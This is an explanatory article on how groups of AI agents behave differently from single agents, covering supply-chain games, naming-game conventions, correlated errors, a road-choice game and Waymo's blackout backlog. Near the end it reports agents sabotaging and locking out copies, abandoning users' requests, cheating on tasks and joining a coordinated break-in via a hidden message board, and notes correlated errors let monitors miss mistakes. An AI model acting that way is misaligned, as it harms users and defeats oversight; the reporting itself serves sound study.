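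Newer models do better in ordinary conditions. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four chains, each run entirely by one model (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.2 Sol). Each agent could see how much stock was on its way. In normal weather, the variance of orders was on average lower than the variance of customer demand at every firm in all four chains. In a simulated chain that followed Sterman's average human rule, the ratio of order variance to demand variance rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. Joo and colleagues did not repeat identical games to measure differences between runs, so this result doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem Long and colleagues found.

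The chains' stability also depended on the conditions. Joo and colleagues placed a port between the factory and the next firm, an importer, and warned all the agents that a typhoon might close it. When the storm seemed to be heading for the port, the Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains ordered between 1.8 and 3.3 times the extra stock called for by a rule based on the expected shortage. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler drained the importer's stock around the time the port closed. The warning raised the costs of the Sonnet and Opus chains for all ten sequences of customer demand. A test in normal weather would have missed this, because nothing would have prompted all four firms to stock up at once.

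### One AI player among simulated people

Experiments with a single AI player mostly use simulated people and simpler programs than LLMs. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Cost Reduction in a Simulated Multi-Echelon Supply Chain*, Paine (2022) replaced one player with an agent in simulated teams modelled on real ones. As the distributor in one team, the agent cut the cost over 52 weeks by 52 per cent, from 5,184 to 2,479. In another team, whose cost was only 928 without the agent, using it as the wholesaler raised the cost to 2,473. A version that kept estimating how its neighbours ordered lowered the second team's cost to 872. So even with only one agent, the benefit depends on who the other players are.

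An agent's effect on costs also depends on its position in the supply chain. In the companion paper, Paine assembled random teams from the ordering rules of 11 real players and averaged the results of 500 games. An agent that learned by trial and error reduced costs by 34 per cent as the retailer, 46 per cent as the wholesaler and 40 per cent as the distributor, but raised them by 30 per cent as the factory.

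Paine also searched for the best values in Sterman's formula for one player among average human-like ones. For the factory, the best values were an α of 1 and a β of 0.048, so it tried to make up its whole shortfall every week and ignored 95 per cent of the beer on the way. In the earlier example, a player with these values would order about 37 extra cases to cover a shortage of 10. Yet the rule cut the team's cost by 52 per cent, probably because a factory has no supplier for its large orders to disturb. If the other three firms used the same rule, they would pass each surge in orders up the chain. Paine does not report testing such a chain, and the extreme values may suit only the one pattern of demand used in the search. Still, the result shows how a test among people could select an agent with the fault that causes the bullwhip effect.

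Other studies of single agents have the same limitation. Rozhkov, Alyamovskaya and Zakhodiakin (2025), in *The beer game bullwhip effect mitigation*, found that a learned ordering policy reduces the bullwhip effect even if only one firm uses it. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained an agent that did better than a standard stock rule when playing with human-like players. They tested it only with teammates of other kinds, and they explain why simply adding independently trained agents could fail. In a version of the game where only the retailer pays for shortages, agents at the other three firms would learn to order nothing, because holding stock costs them money and running out doesn't.

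None of these studies put an AI player among live people. No published study appears to test the same agent both as the only AI among people and in a chain of its own copies, with the same demand, delays and measure of success. Comparing Paine's 52 per cent saving with the 80 per cent that Long and colleagues report can't replace such a test, because the two figures come from different kinds of agent, games of different lengths and different human benchmarks.

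The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who placed one stronger model among three weaker ones. When the stronger model ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that firm's own costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose above that of four weaker models. It made orders somewhat steadier only when it ran the retailer. Total cost was lowest when the stronger model ran all four firms. With DeepSeek models, it averaged 487, compared with 751 for four weaker agents, and with GPT models, 567 compared with 642. A company that tried the stronger model only at its distributor would have seen total costs rise and might have rejected it, missing the savings from using it throughout the chain.

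## How group size changes what copies of a model agree on

Every supply chain in those experiments had four firms, so the experiments could not show how behaviour changes as the number of copies grows. Researchers have varied that number in a much simpler setting, where agents only have to agree on a word. All the agents run the same model, so the share of copies stays at 100 per cent and only the group size changes.

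### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how conventions, such as greetings or names for things, arise without anyone in charge. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Both then see each other's choice. Each agent's prompt describes only its last five interactions.

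The rules don't reward agreement across the whole group. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population, so an agent can't tell whether its group has two members or 10,000. A group can still settle on one word, because an agent that has recently seen a word tends to use it with its next partner.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents and used ten letters of the alphabet as the words. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, Meta's open model. With each model, the agents in a group came to agree on one letter. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

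Some letters won much more often than others. For two of the Llama versions, single agents already favoured some letters on their first move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference on the first move, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

To find out where the preference came from, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M and followed Llama 3.1 through its first three interactions. It chose M 50.8, 48.7 and 56.3 per cent of the time, respectively, and only the last figure differs significantly from an even split. The preference appears when an agent has to weigh conflicting experiences. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A test of the first move can't detect this difference, because the agent has no history yet.

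Flint Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. With enough committed agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2 per cent of the group, a single agent among about 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter with no committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar spread among other models. With two of the models, groups switched at 20 per cent. With five, they needed 30 per cent or more, and with two, they never switched at any share tested.

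Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that such conventions are spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. The models may be reproducing research from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked took it for a two-player game. They add that agents following a memorised rule to keep a winning word would not adopt a committed minority's word.

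This dispute matters more for explaining human society than for predicting a group's behavior. Familiarity with the game could explain why the agents agree at all, but not why they agree on M when a single agent starts with no preference.

### From two agents to a million

The same three researchers and a physicist, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, QwQ-32B from the Qwen family, and Llama 3.1 70B. The agents chose between two words, and the researchers tried eleven pairs that are sensitive to social bias, such as "he" and "she". The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

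With 24 agents, the groups departed from the first choice of a single agent in three ways:

- **Interaction amplified a preference.** Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups agreed on "Mexican" more often than this lean would suggest.
- **It created a preference.** Single agents running the same two models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
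- **It reversed a preference.** Single agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but their groups more often agreed on "gay".

The result also depended on the model in ways that agents' first choices did not show. Single agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" across all four models, but groups running QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

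Larger groups were more predictable with every model and word pair. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, luck in the first few interactions can fill every agent's memory with one word, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In a group of 1,000, early luck favoring one word is largely canceled out by early luck favoring the other. Agreement takes longer, so a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses has time to build up.

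Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse the preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", and the preference switched to "gay" only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong word for a larger group.

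Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more". A few small groups of QwQ agents also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife".

Flint and colleagues repeated the experiments with different memory lengths, rewards and levels of randomness, and found the same general patterns. In another version, the agents exchanged short written reasons for their choices. Groups of neutral agents again developed preferences, which were stronger in larger groups, but the researchers say they need more tests to find out whether reversals also occur in this version.

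### A table of choices in place of the model

Running a language model for every choice in a group of 10,000 would take too much computation, so Flint and colleagues found a substitute. An agent's choice depends only on its memory and the fixed text of the prompt, and the number of possible memories is limited. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents picks one of two words. A memory of up to five interactions can therefore take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms.

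For each form, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded in a table the probability it assigned to each word. In the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory in this table and picks a word at random according to the probabilities recorded there. No language model runs during the simulation.

The table is useful only if it matches the answers the model writes. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked 64 entries for Phi-4 against 1,000 written answers each. Four differed at the 5 per cent significance level, and about three would be expected by chance. The researchers also ran groups of live models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations. These checks support the method well, though the largest groups were only simulated.

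### The mean-field equation

In a very large group, luck averages out, and an equation can replace the simulation. Physicists call this approach mean-field theory, because it treats each agent as meeting a typical sample of the whole group. Number the possible memories, and let x_k be the fraction of agents with memory k. The fraction then changes at the rate:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

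The term −x_k represents agents that have memory k and replace it by playing again. The double sum counts the agents that acquire memory k. An agent has memory i with probability x_i, its partner has memory j with probability x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that their interaction leaves the agent with memory k. Each agent plays once per unit of time on average.

The table gives every P_k(i, j). If an agent with memory i picks the first word with probability q(i), then the agent and a partner with memory j both pick it with probability q(i)·q(j), and neither picks it with probability (1 − q(i))·(1 − q(j)). Only the agent picks it with probability q(i)·(1 − q(j)), and only the partner picks it with probability (1 − q(i))·q(j). Each outcome leads to one new memory.

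A smaller example shows how first choices can mislead. Suppose that agents remember only their last interaction and choose between words A and B by these rules:

- On the first move, pick A 35 per cent of the time.
- After a match, repeat the word.
- After playing A and meeting B, stay with A 20 per cent of the time.
- After playing B and meeting A, switch to A 90 per cent of the time.

Let m be the probability that a randomly chosen agent picks A. Two agents match on A with probability m², and both then repeat it. An agent plays A and meets B with probability m(1 − m), and plays B and meets A with the same probability. After an interaction, an agent's probability of picking A is therefore m² + (0.2 + 0.9)·m(1 − m). Subtracting the old value, m, gives the rate of change:

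dm/dt = 0.1·m(1 − m)

This is positive whenever m is between 0 and 1, so A keeps gaining until everyone uses it. A starts at 35 per cent, passes one half after each agent has played about six times, and passes 98 per cent after about 45. The agents favour B on their first move by nearly two to one, but a large group always ends up with A because an agent gives up B slightly more readily than A after a mismatch.

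When two such agents play only each other, they match on A at the first attempt 12 per cent of the time and on B 42 per cent of the time. Otherwise they keep playing until they match, and 69 per cent of these later matches are on A. Overall, the pair settles on A only 44 per cent of the time. The same rules therefore favour B in a pair and A in a large group, a reversal like the one in Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay".

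### Which agreements last

A fixed point of the mean-field equation is a state in which the fractions x_k don't change. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only that word always picks it. But agreement might not survive a small disturbance, so Flint and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a few agents had different memories.

While the disturbance is small, terms that multiply two small quantities barely matter. Dropping them leaves linear equations whose coefficients form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its largest eigenvalue is the growth rate of the disturbance that grows fastest or shrinks slowest. The agreement is stable if this eigenvalue is negative, because all small disturbances die out, but some grow if it is positive. In the example with A and B, the largest eigenvalue is −0.1 when everyone uses A and +0.1 when everyone uses B.

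The 2025 version lists these values for all 44 combinations of model and word pair. The table gives three of them.

| Model and words | Growth rate near agreement on the first word | Growth rate near agreement on the second word | Outcome in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: "straight", "gay" | +0.255 | −0.060 | Agree on "gay" |
| Llama: "less", "more" | +0.207 | +0.169 | Remain mixed |
| GPT-4o: "straight", "gay" | −0.279 | −0.818 | Agree on "gay" |

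Both Llama cases contain a real instability. If a large group of Llama agents had agreed on "straight", the fastest-growing kind of small disturbance would double in size about every three plays per agent. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word can't last, so the group never settles.

In the GPT-4o case, agreement on either word would be stable, but a large group that starts with empty memories always agrees on "gay", the word that single agents favour less. A test only for growing disturbances would miss this shift in outcome.

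In 32 of the 44 combinations, including this one, agreement on either word is stable. The word a group settles on then depends on its starting conditions as well as on how its agents respond. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that large groups with the same starting conditions never reach the other word, even where agreement on it would be stable. A group whose agents already had memories of other games might reach it, so "always" applies only to groups with the same starting conditions.

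### What one agent can reveal about a group

Flint and colleagues obtained every probability in their table for the naming game by questioning one model at a time, and they used the table to predict what groups of any size would do, much as a car's measured response can be used to predict how a platoon will behave. For this game, their method contradicts Quadir's claim that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" the outcomes that a model produces among copies of itself. A model's first choice predicts the group's behavior poorly because it is only one of the table's 1,365 entries.

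When a model has a strong initial preference, testing one agent can be enough to identify the convention a group will adopt. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents running five of the models always picked the first of ten names in the list, so they matched in every one of their first 20 interactions.

Measuring the whole response function is practical here because the game is small. With ten words instead of two, each interaction would have 100 possible outcomes, and five interactions could produce about ten billion memories. Agents that read documents or negotiate in ordinary language have far too many possible histories to list. A tester would need a simpler summary of how they respond, and would have to show that it predicts how real groups behave.

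De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found such a summary for a different task in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). They showed an agent the opinions of every other agent in its group and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and answered in turn. The study covered nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions on topics from gun control to pizza and pasta.

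The researchers let m run from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed one curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h measures its own lean. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. But if a large group of such agents starts with nearly everyone holding the second opinion, the equation predicts that about 94 per cent will go on holding it, because each agent's tendency to follow the majority outweighs its own lean.

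With β at 2, a group can remain on the disfavoured side if h is between about −0.27 and 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues calculated this limit for each value of β and tested it in simulations that started with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The limit correctly separated the pairs for which the group stayed there from those for which it switched to the favoured side. Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could get stuck this way on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, and groups of GPT-5 mini on about 30 per cent.

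The group could also stay on the disfavoured side after the outside influence that moved it there was gone. In one run with Gemma, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back when the researchers removed those agents.

In this task, however, the response function changes with group size because the prompt lists every other agent. De Marzo and colleagues measured it for three models in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the agents' own lean tended to weaken, while their tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or strengthened. A response function measured in a group of 50 may therefore be wrong for a group of 500. The naming game avoids this problem because an agent's prompt looks the same in a group of any size.

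Across five wordings of the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs might be able to get stuck with one wording and not with another. So a tester would have to measure the response with the prompt that the deployed agents will use.

### How far the results reach

GPT-4o and the other models in the naming-game study were already well behind the best available when the study appeared in August 2026, so its thresholds may not apply to current models. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to follow the majority more strongly. This suggests that group effects won't disappear as models improve, but it doesn't show what a newer model would do in the naming game.

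Flint and colleagues also let any agent meet any other. Deployed agents usually deal with a limited set of partners, which can let different words survive in different parts of a group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same tables to study networked agents, and labels some word pairs "mixed-state" because the group doesn't agree within 100,000 rounds.

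The practical harm is also uncertain. Flint and colleagues measure a mismatch between a single agent's preference and its group's choice, and they don't say which word would be better. Agreement on "his" instead of "her" in a game with no further context is evidence that a neutral first answer from one agent doesn't guarantee a neutral group, but not that the same agents would discriminate in hiring or lending.

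Each group in the naming-game study contained only copies of a single model, so the results show the effect of the number of copies, not their share of a mixed group. Llama's preference reversed in groups of six or more copies. The study did not test whether six copies in a group with eighteen people would settle on the same word, which would depend on how the people responded to a mismatch.

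## Identical agents that make the same choice at the same time

In the naming game, copies of a model came to agree by meeting repeatedly. Copies can also act alike without meeting, because they respond the same way to the same situation. They all act at once, so a disturbance does not have to grow as it passes from one agent to the next, the way it does along a line of cars or up a supply chain.

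Correlated behaviour helps agents that need to agree on a word, but it causes trouble when agents share something with limited capacity, such as a road or a queue. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, acting for different people, that all use an online service with a limit on requests. It also describes a real case in which crawlers competing to download training data accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

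### How correlation inflates total demand

Suppose N agents each decide whether to request one unit of a shared resource in a given minute, and each makes a request with probability q. Let X be 1 for an agent that makes a request and 0 for one that doesn't. The variance of X is σ² = q(1 − q). The correlation ρ between two agents' choices is their covariance divided by σ². It is 0 if the choices are independent and 1 if the agents always choose alike.

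Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of total demand. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each, so:

variance of total demand = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a ρ of 0.1, the last bracket is 100.9, so the variance is about 101 times what it would be if the agents chose independently. If each agent makes a request half the time, average demand is 500 requests in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 16 to 159.

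A correlation of 0.1 between two agents is hard to notice. If each makes a request in half of all minutes, they make the same choice in 50 per cent of minutes when they are independent and in 55 per cent when their correlation is 0.1.

Adding agents doesn't average these swings away. If agents choose independently, the standard deviation of demand is 5 per cent of the group's size for 100 agents and 1.6 per cent for 1,000, and it keeps falling as the group grows. When ρ is 0.1, it stays above about 16 per cent for a group of any size.

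The formula doesn't show how often demand will exceed capacity, because different patterns of behaviour can produce the same ρ. Here are two ways for 1,000 agents to reach a ρ of 0.1:

- **Rare unanimity.** In one minute out of ten, all the agents make the same choice, which is a request half the time. In the other nine, they choose independently. Demand is 1,000 in 5 per cent of minutes, zero in another 5 per cent and close to 500 in the rest.
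- **Constant drift.** Each minute, shared conditions move every agent's probability of making a request to either 34 or 66 per cent. Demand is always close to 340 or 660.

Rare unanimity overloads the system in about 5 per cent of minutes, whether the capacity is 550 or 750. Constant drift overloads it in half of all minutes if the capacity is 550, but almost never if it is 750. Independent agents would exceed 550 less than once in a thousand minutes.

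### Why a test of one agent cannot reveal ρ

When N is 1, the term (N − 1)ρ is zero, so the variance is σ² whatever the value of ρ. A single-agent test therefore provides no information about the correlation.

Testing one agent among humans doesn't reveal ρ, because ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices and the group contains only one agent. Suppose K of 1,000 participants are copies with a ρ of 0.1, and the humans choose independently of everyone else. If each participant's demand has variance σ², the variance of total demand is σ²(1,000 + K(K − 1)ρ).

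| Copies among 1,000 participants | Variance, relative to independent choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 101 |

The extra variance grows roughly with the square of the agents' share, so a trial with ten copies would almost certainly miss it.

A tester can still estimate ρ without assembling a large group if the agents don't influence one another. The tester gives each of many situations to several fresh copies and compares their choices. Copies that share a weakness will fail in the same situations, while copies that fail independently will mostly fail in different ones.

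### Measured correlations

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used this method on four small open models. They ran each model several times on the same sets of 50 questions and recorded which answers were wrong. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.

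They also convert ρ into an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ however many copies are added. At a ρ of 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In simulated betting markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The markets were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone.

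Part of the similarity comes from training models to favour the kinds of answers that raters prefer, as developers often do. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step, and found that ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger version also became more accurate, so a developer who tested single copies would have seen only an improvement.

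Correlated errors also make one model less effective at checking another. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of situations and its monitor misjudges 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets past the monitor in 0.5 per cent of situations. This rises to about 3 per cent at a ρ of 0.40 and nearly 5 per cent at 0.68, where the monitor misses almost every mistake. Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor than for the agent, ideally one from a different family.

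Using models from different companies may not prevent agents from making the same choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unforeseeable event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Even two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have errors with a correlation of exactly 1.

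*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of agreement between models beyond what independence would predict depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions are compared. These choices matter for deciding whether AI systems are unusually alike, but less for an overloaded queue, which fails when too many requests arrive at once, whatever the reason.

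### Copies that are trying to differ

Researchers need to give agents and people the same task to find out whether agents are more alike than people are. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to do tasks such as naming a letter or a city. Some participants earned a reward for matching a partner, and others for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

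| Reward | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but identical copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Agreement fell when the researchers paired different models, gave the models different personas or raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Having a model list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped. People were better at giving different answers than the models were, even when the models ran at extreme temperatures.

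Anthropic saw the same tendency in longer tasks with its own models. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a software project) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 35 per cent of all possible pairs therefore chose the same name, although they could have chosen almost anything. In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

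A duplicate branch name is only a nuisance, but similar choices did more harm in two other experiments. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if they all defect. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In the other experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs, about 20,500 requests for each.

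Asking that often might work well for a single agent with a queue to itself. But similarity may not be the whole explanation, because an agent whose requests keep failing also has a reason to ask more often. Anthropic describes these experiments only briefly and gives no results for people doing the same tasks.

### The same roads with people, agents and both

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the same game with groups of people, groups of agents and mixed groups. Each day, every player chooses between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an equal split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Before choosing, players receive a message that names the previous day's less crowded road and warns that many drivers may switch to it.

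In groups of 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, the warning caused most agents to avoid the emptier road. About 96 per cent used the same road, and the average trip took 95 minutes, compared with 64 without the warning. An agent on the crowded road could typically have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few switched, and the pattern was still there after 100 days.

The variance formula shows roughly how alike these agents were. If a share a of the group uses one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160(a − ½)² minutes. When each agent is equally likely to take either road, the expected value of this average is 60 + (40/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With 50 agents, this is 60.8 minutes if they choose independently (ρ = 0), and an average of 95 minutes corresponds to a ρ of about 0.87.

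People who received the same message stayed close to an equal split, and their habits varied much more than the agents' did. In groups of 20, 98 of 100 agents took the emptier road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. Other people took it consistently, so people's choices largely balanced out.

The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20. The table gives average trip times in minutes.

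| Agents in a group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 |

A tester who tried five agents among 15 people would have found nothing wrong, and with ten agents the group's average was still normal. People kept it normal by moving to the road that the agents avoided, which could not happen when all 20 members were agents. People took the emptier road 65 per cent of the time with five agents in the group, 83 per cent with ten and 91 per cent with 15.

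The problem shows up earlier when travel times are averaged separately for people and agents than when they are averaged together. With ten agents, their trips already took nine minutes longer on average than people's. That delay would matter to anyone who sent an agent to act for them, even if the road system as a whole seemed to be working.

The groups at the two ends of the table are less comparable with the rest because the researchers ran them at other times. The researchers also told all the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged the agents to try to outguess them. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that the same agents can do well among people but badly among copies of themselves.

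### Conflict and imitation between copies

Agents with different instructions can still react alike. In the Anthropic experiment where three agents tried to convert the same program to different languages, the agents were copies of one model and didn't know about each other at first. With every model tested, they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Each then protected its own work and sabotaged the others, giving them more reason to do the same.

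The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended.

A truce was not always a good result. Agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to one. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' requests. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

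The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence that behaviour also spreads from one agent to another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. At its height, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board took part, up from about 20 per cent before one of them showed that a method worked. This timing suggests that they influenced one another. But most had found the board while looking for ways to cheat on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they weren't a random sample. About 95 per cent were also copies of a single research model, so some might have acted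 alike without reading any messages. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how an agent with an ordinary task would respond to the board.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights, which put hundreds of copies of Waymo's driving system in the same situation. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

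According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

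The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

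This can happen even when every car behaves sensibly. Suppose that 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If 829 cars each ask once an hour, the workers can keep up. If each car asks twice, 1,658 requests arrive, and after an hour 458 are still waiting. A new request then takes about 23 minutes to reach a worker. A test with one car asking twice an hour would not reveal this delay, because a single cautious car would get a quick answer.

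The staffing in this example is invented. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how many simultaneous requests the company could have handled.

Waymo connects the problem to the size of its fleet. It says it set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and is now refining them "to match our current scale". The same approach had worked in smaller power cuts. The problem depended on how many Waymo cars relied on the same remote staff, not on their share of the city's traffic, because human drivers sent no requests to those staff.

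According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. His view fits the calculation, in which more staff or an earlier suspension would have prevented the backlog. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region should shorten the queue, but it also gives every car there the same information, so an error in that information would affect them all at once.

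### Whether variety and newer models will solve the problem

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. There is some evidence that variety helps. In the road game, Ezaki and colleagues gave only some agents the warning and the rest plain travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. Begin and colleagues reduced ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert.

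The amount of variety needed depends on the number of agents. At a ρ of 0.40, the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured between different models, even an unlimited number of agents is equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. If variety reduced ρ to 0.01, the total demand of 1,000 agents would still have 11 times the variance of independent demand. For the variance to stay below twice that of independent demand, ρ would have to be about 0.001 or less.

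Different histories may also matter less in an emergency. Waymo's cars were on different streets with different passengers, but many of them requested help because of the same power cut. Anthropic expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Another reply is that newer models coordinate better, as Mythos 5 did in the conflict over programming languages. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents proposed more profitable but less ethical business plans than a single agent did. The difference in ethics was much smaller with the newer Opus 4.5.

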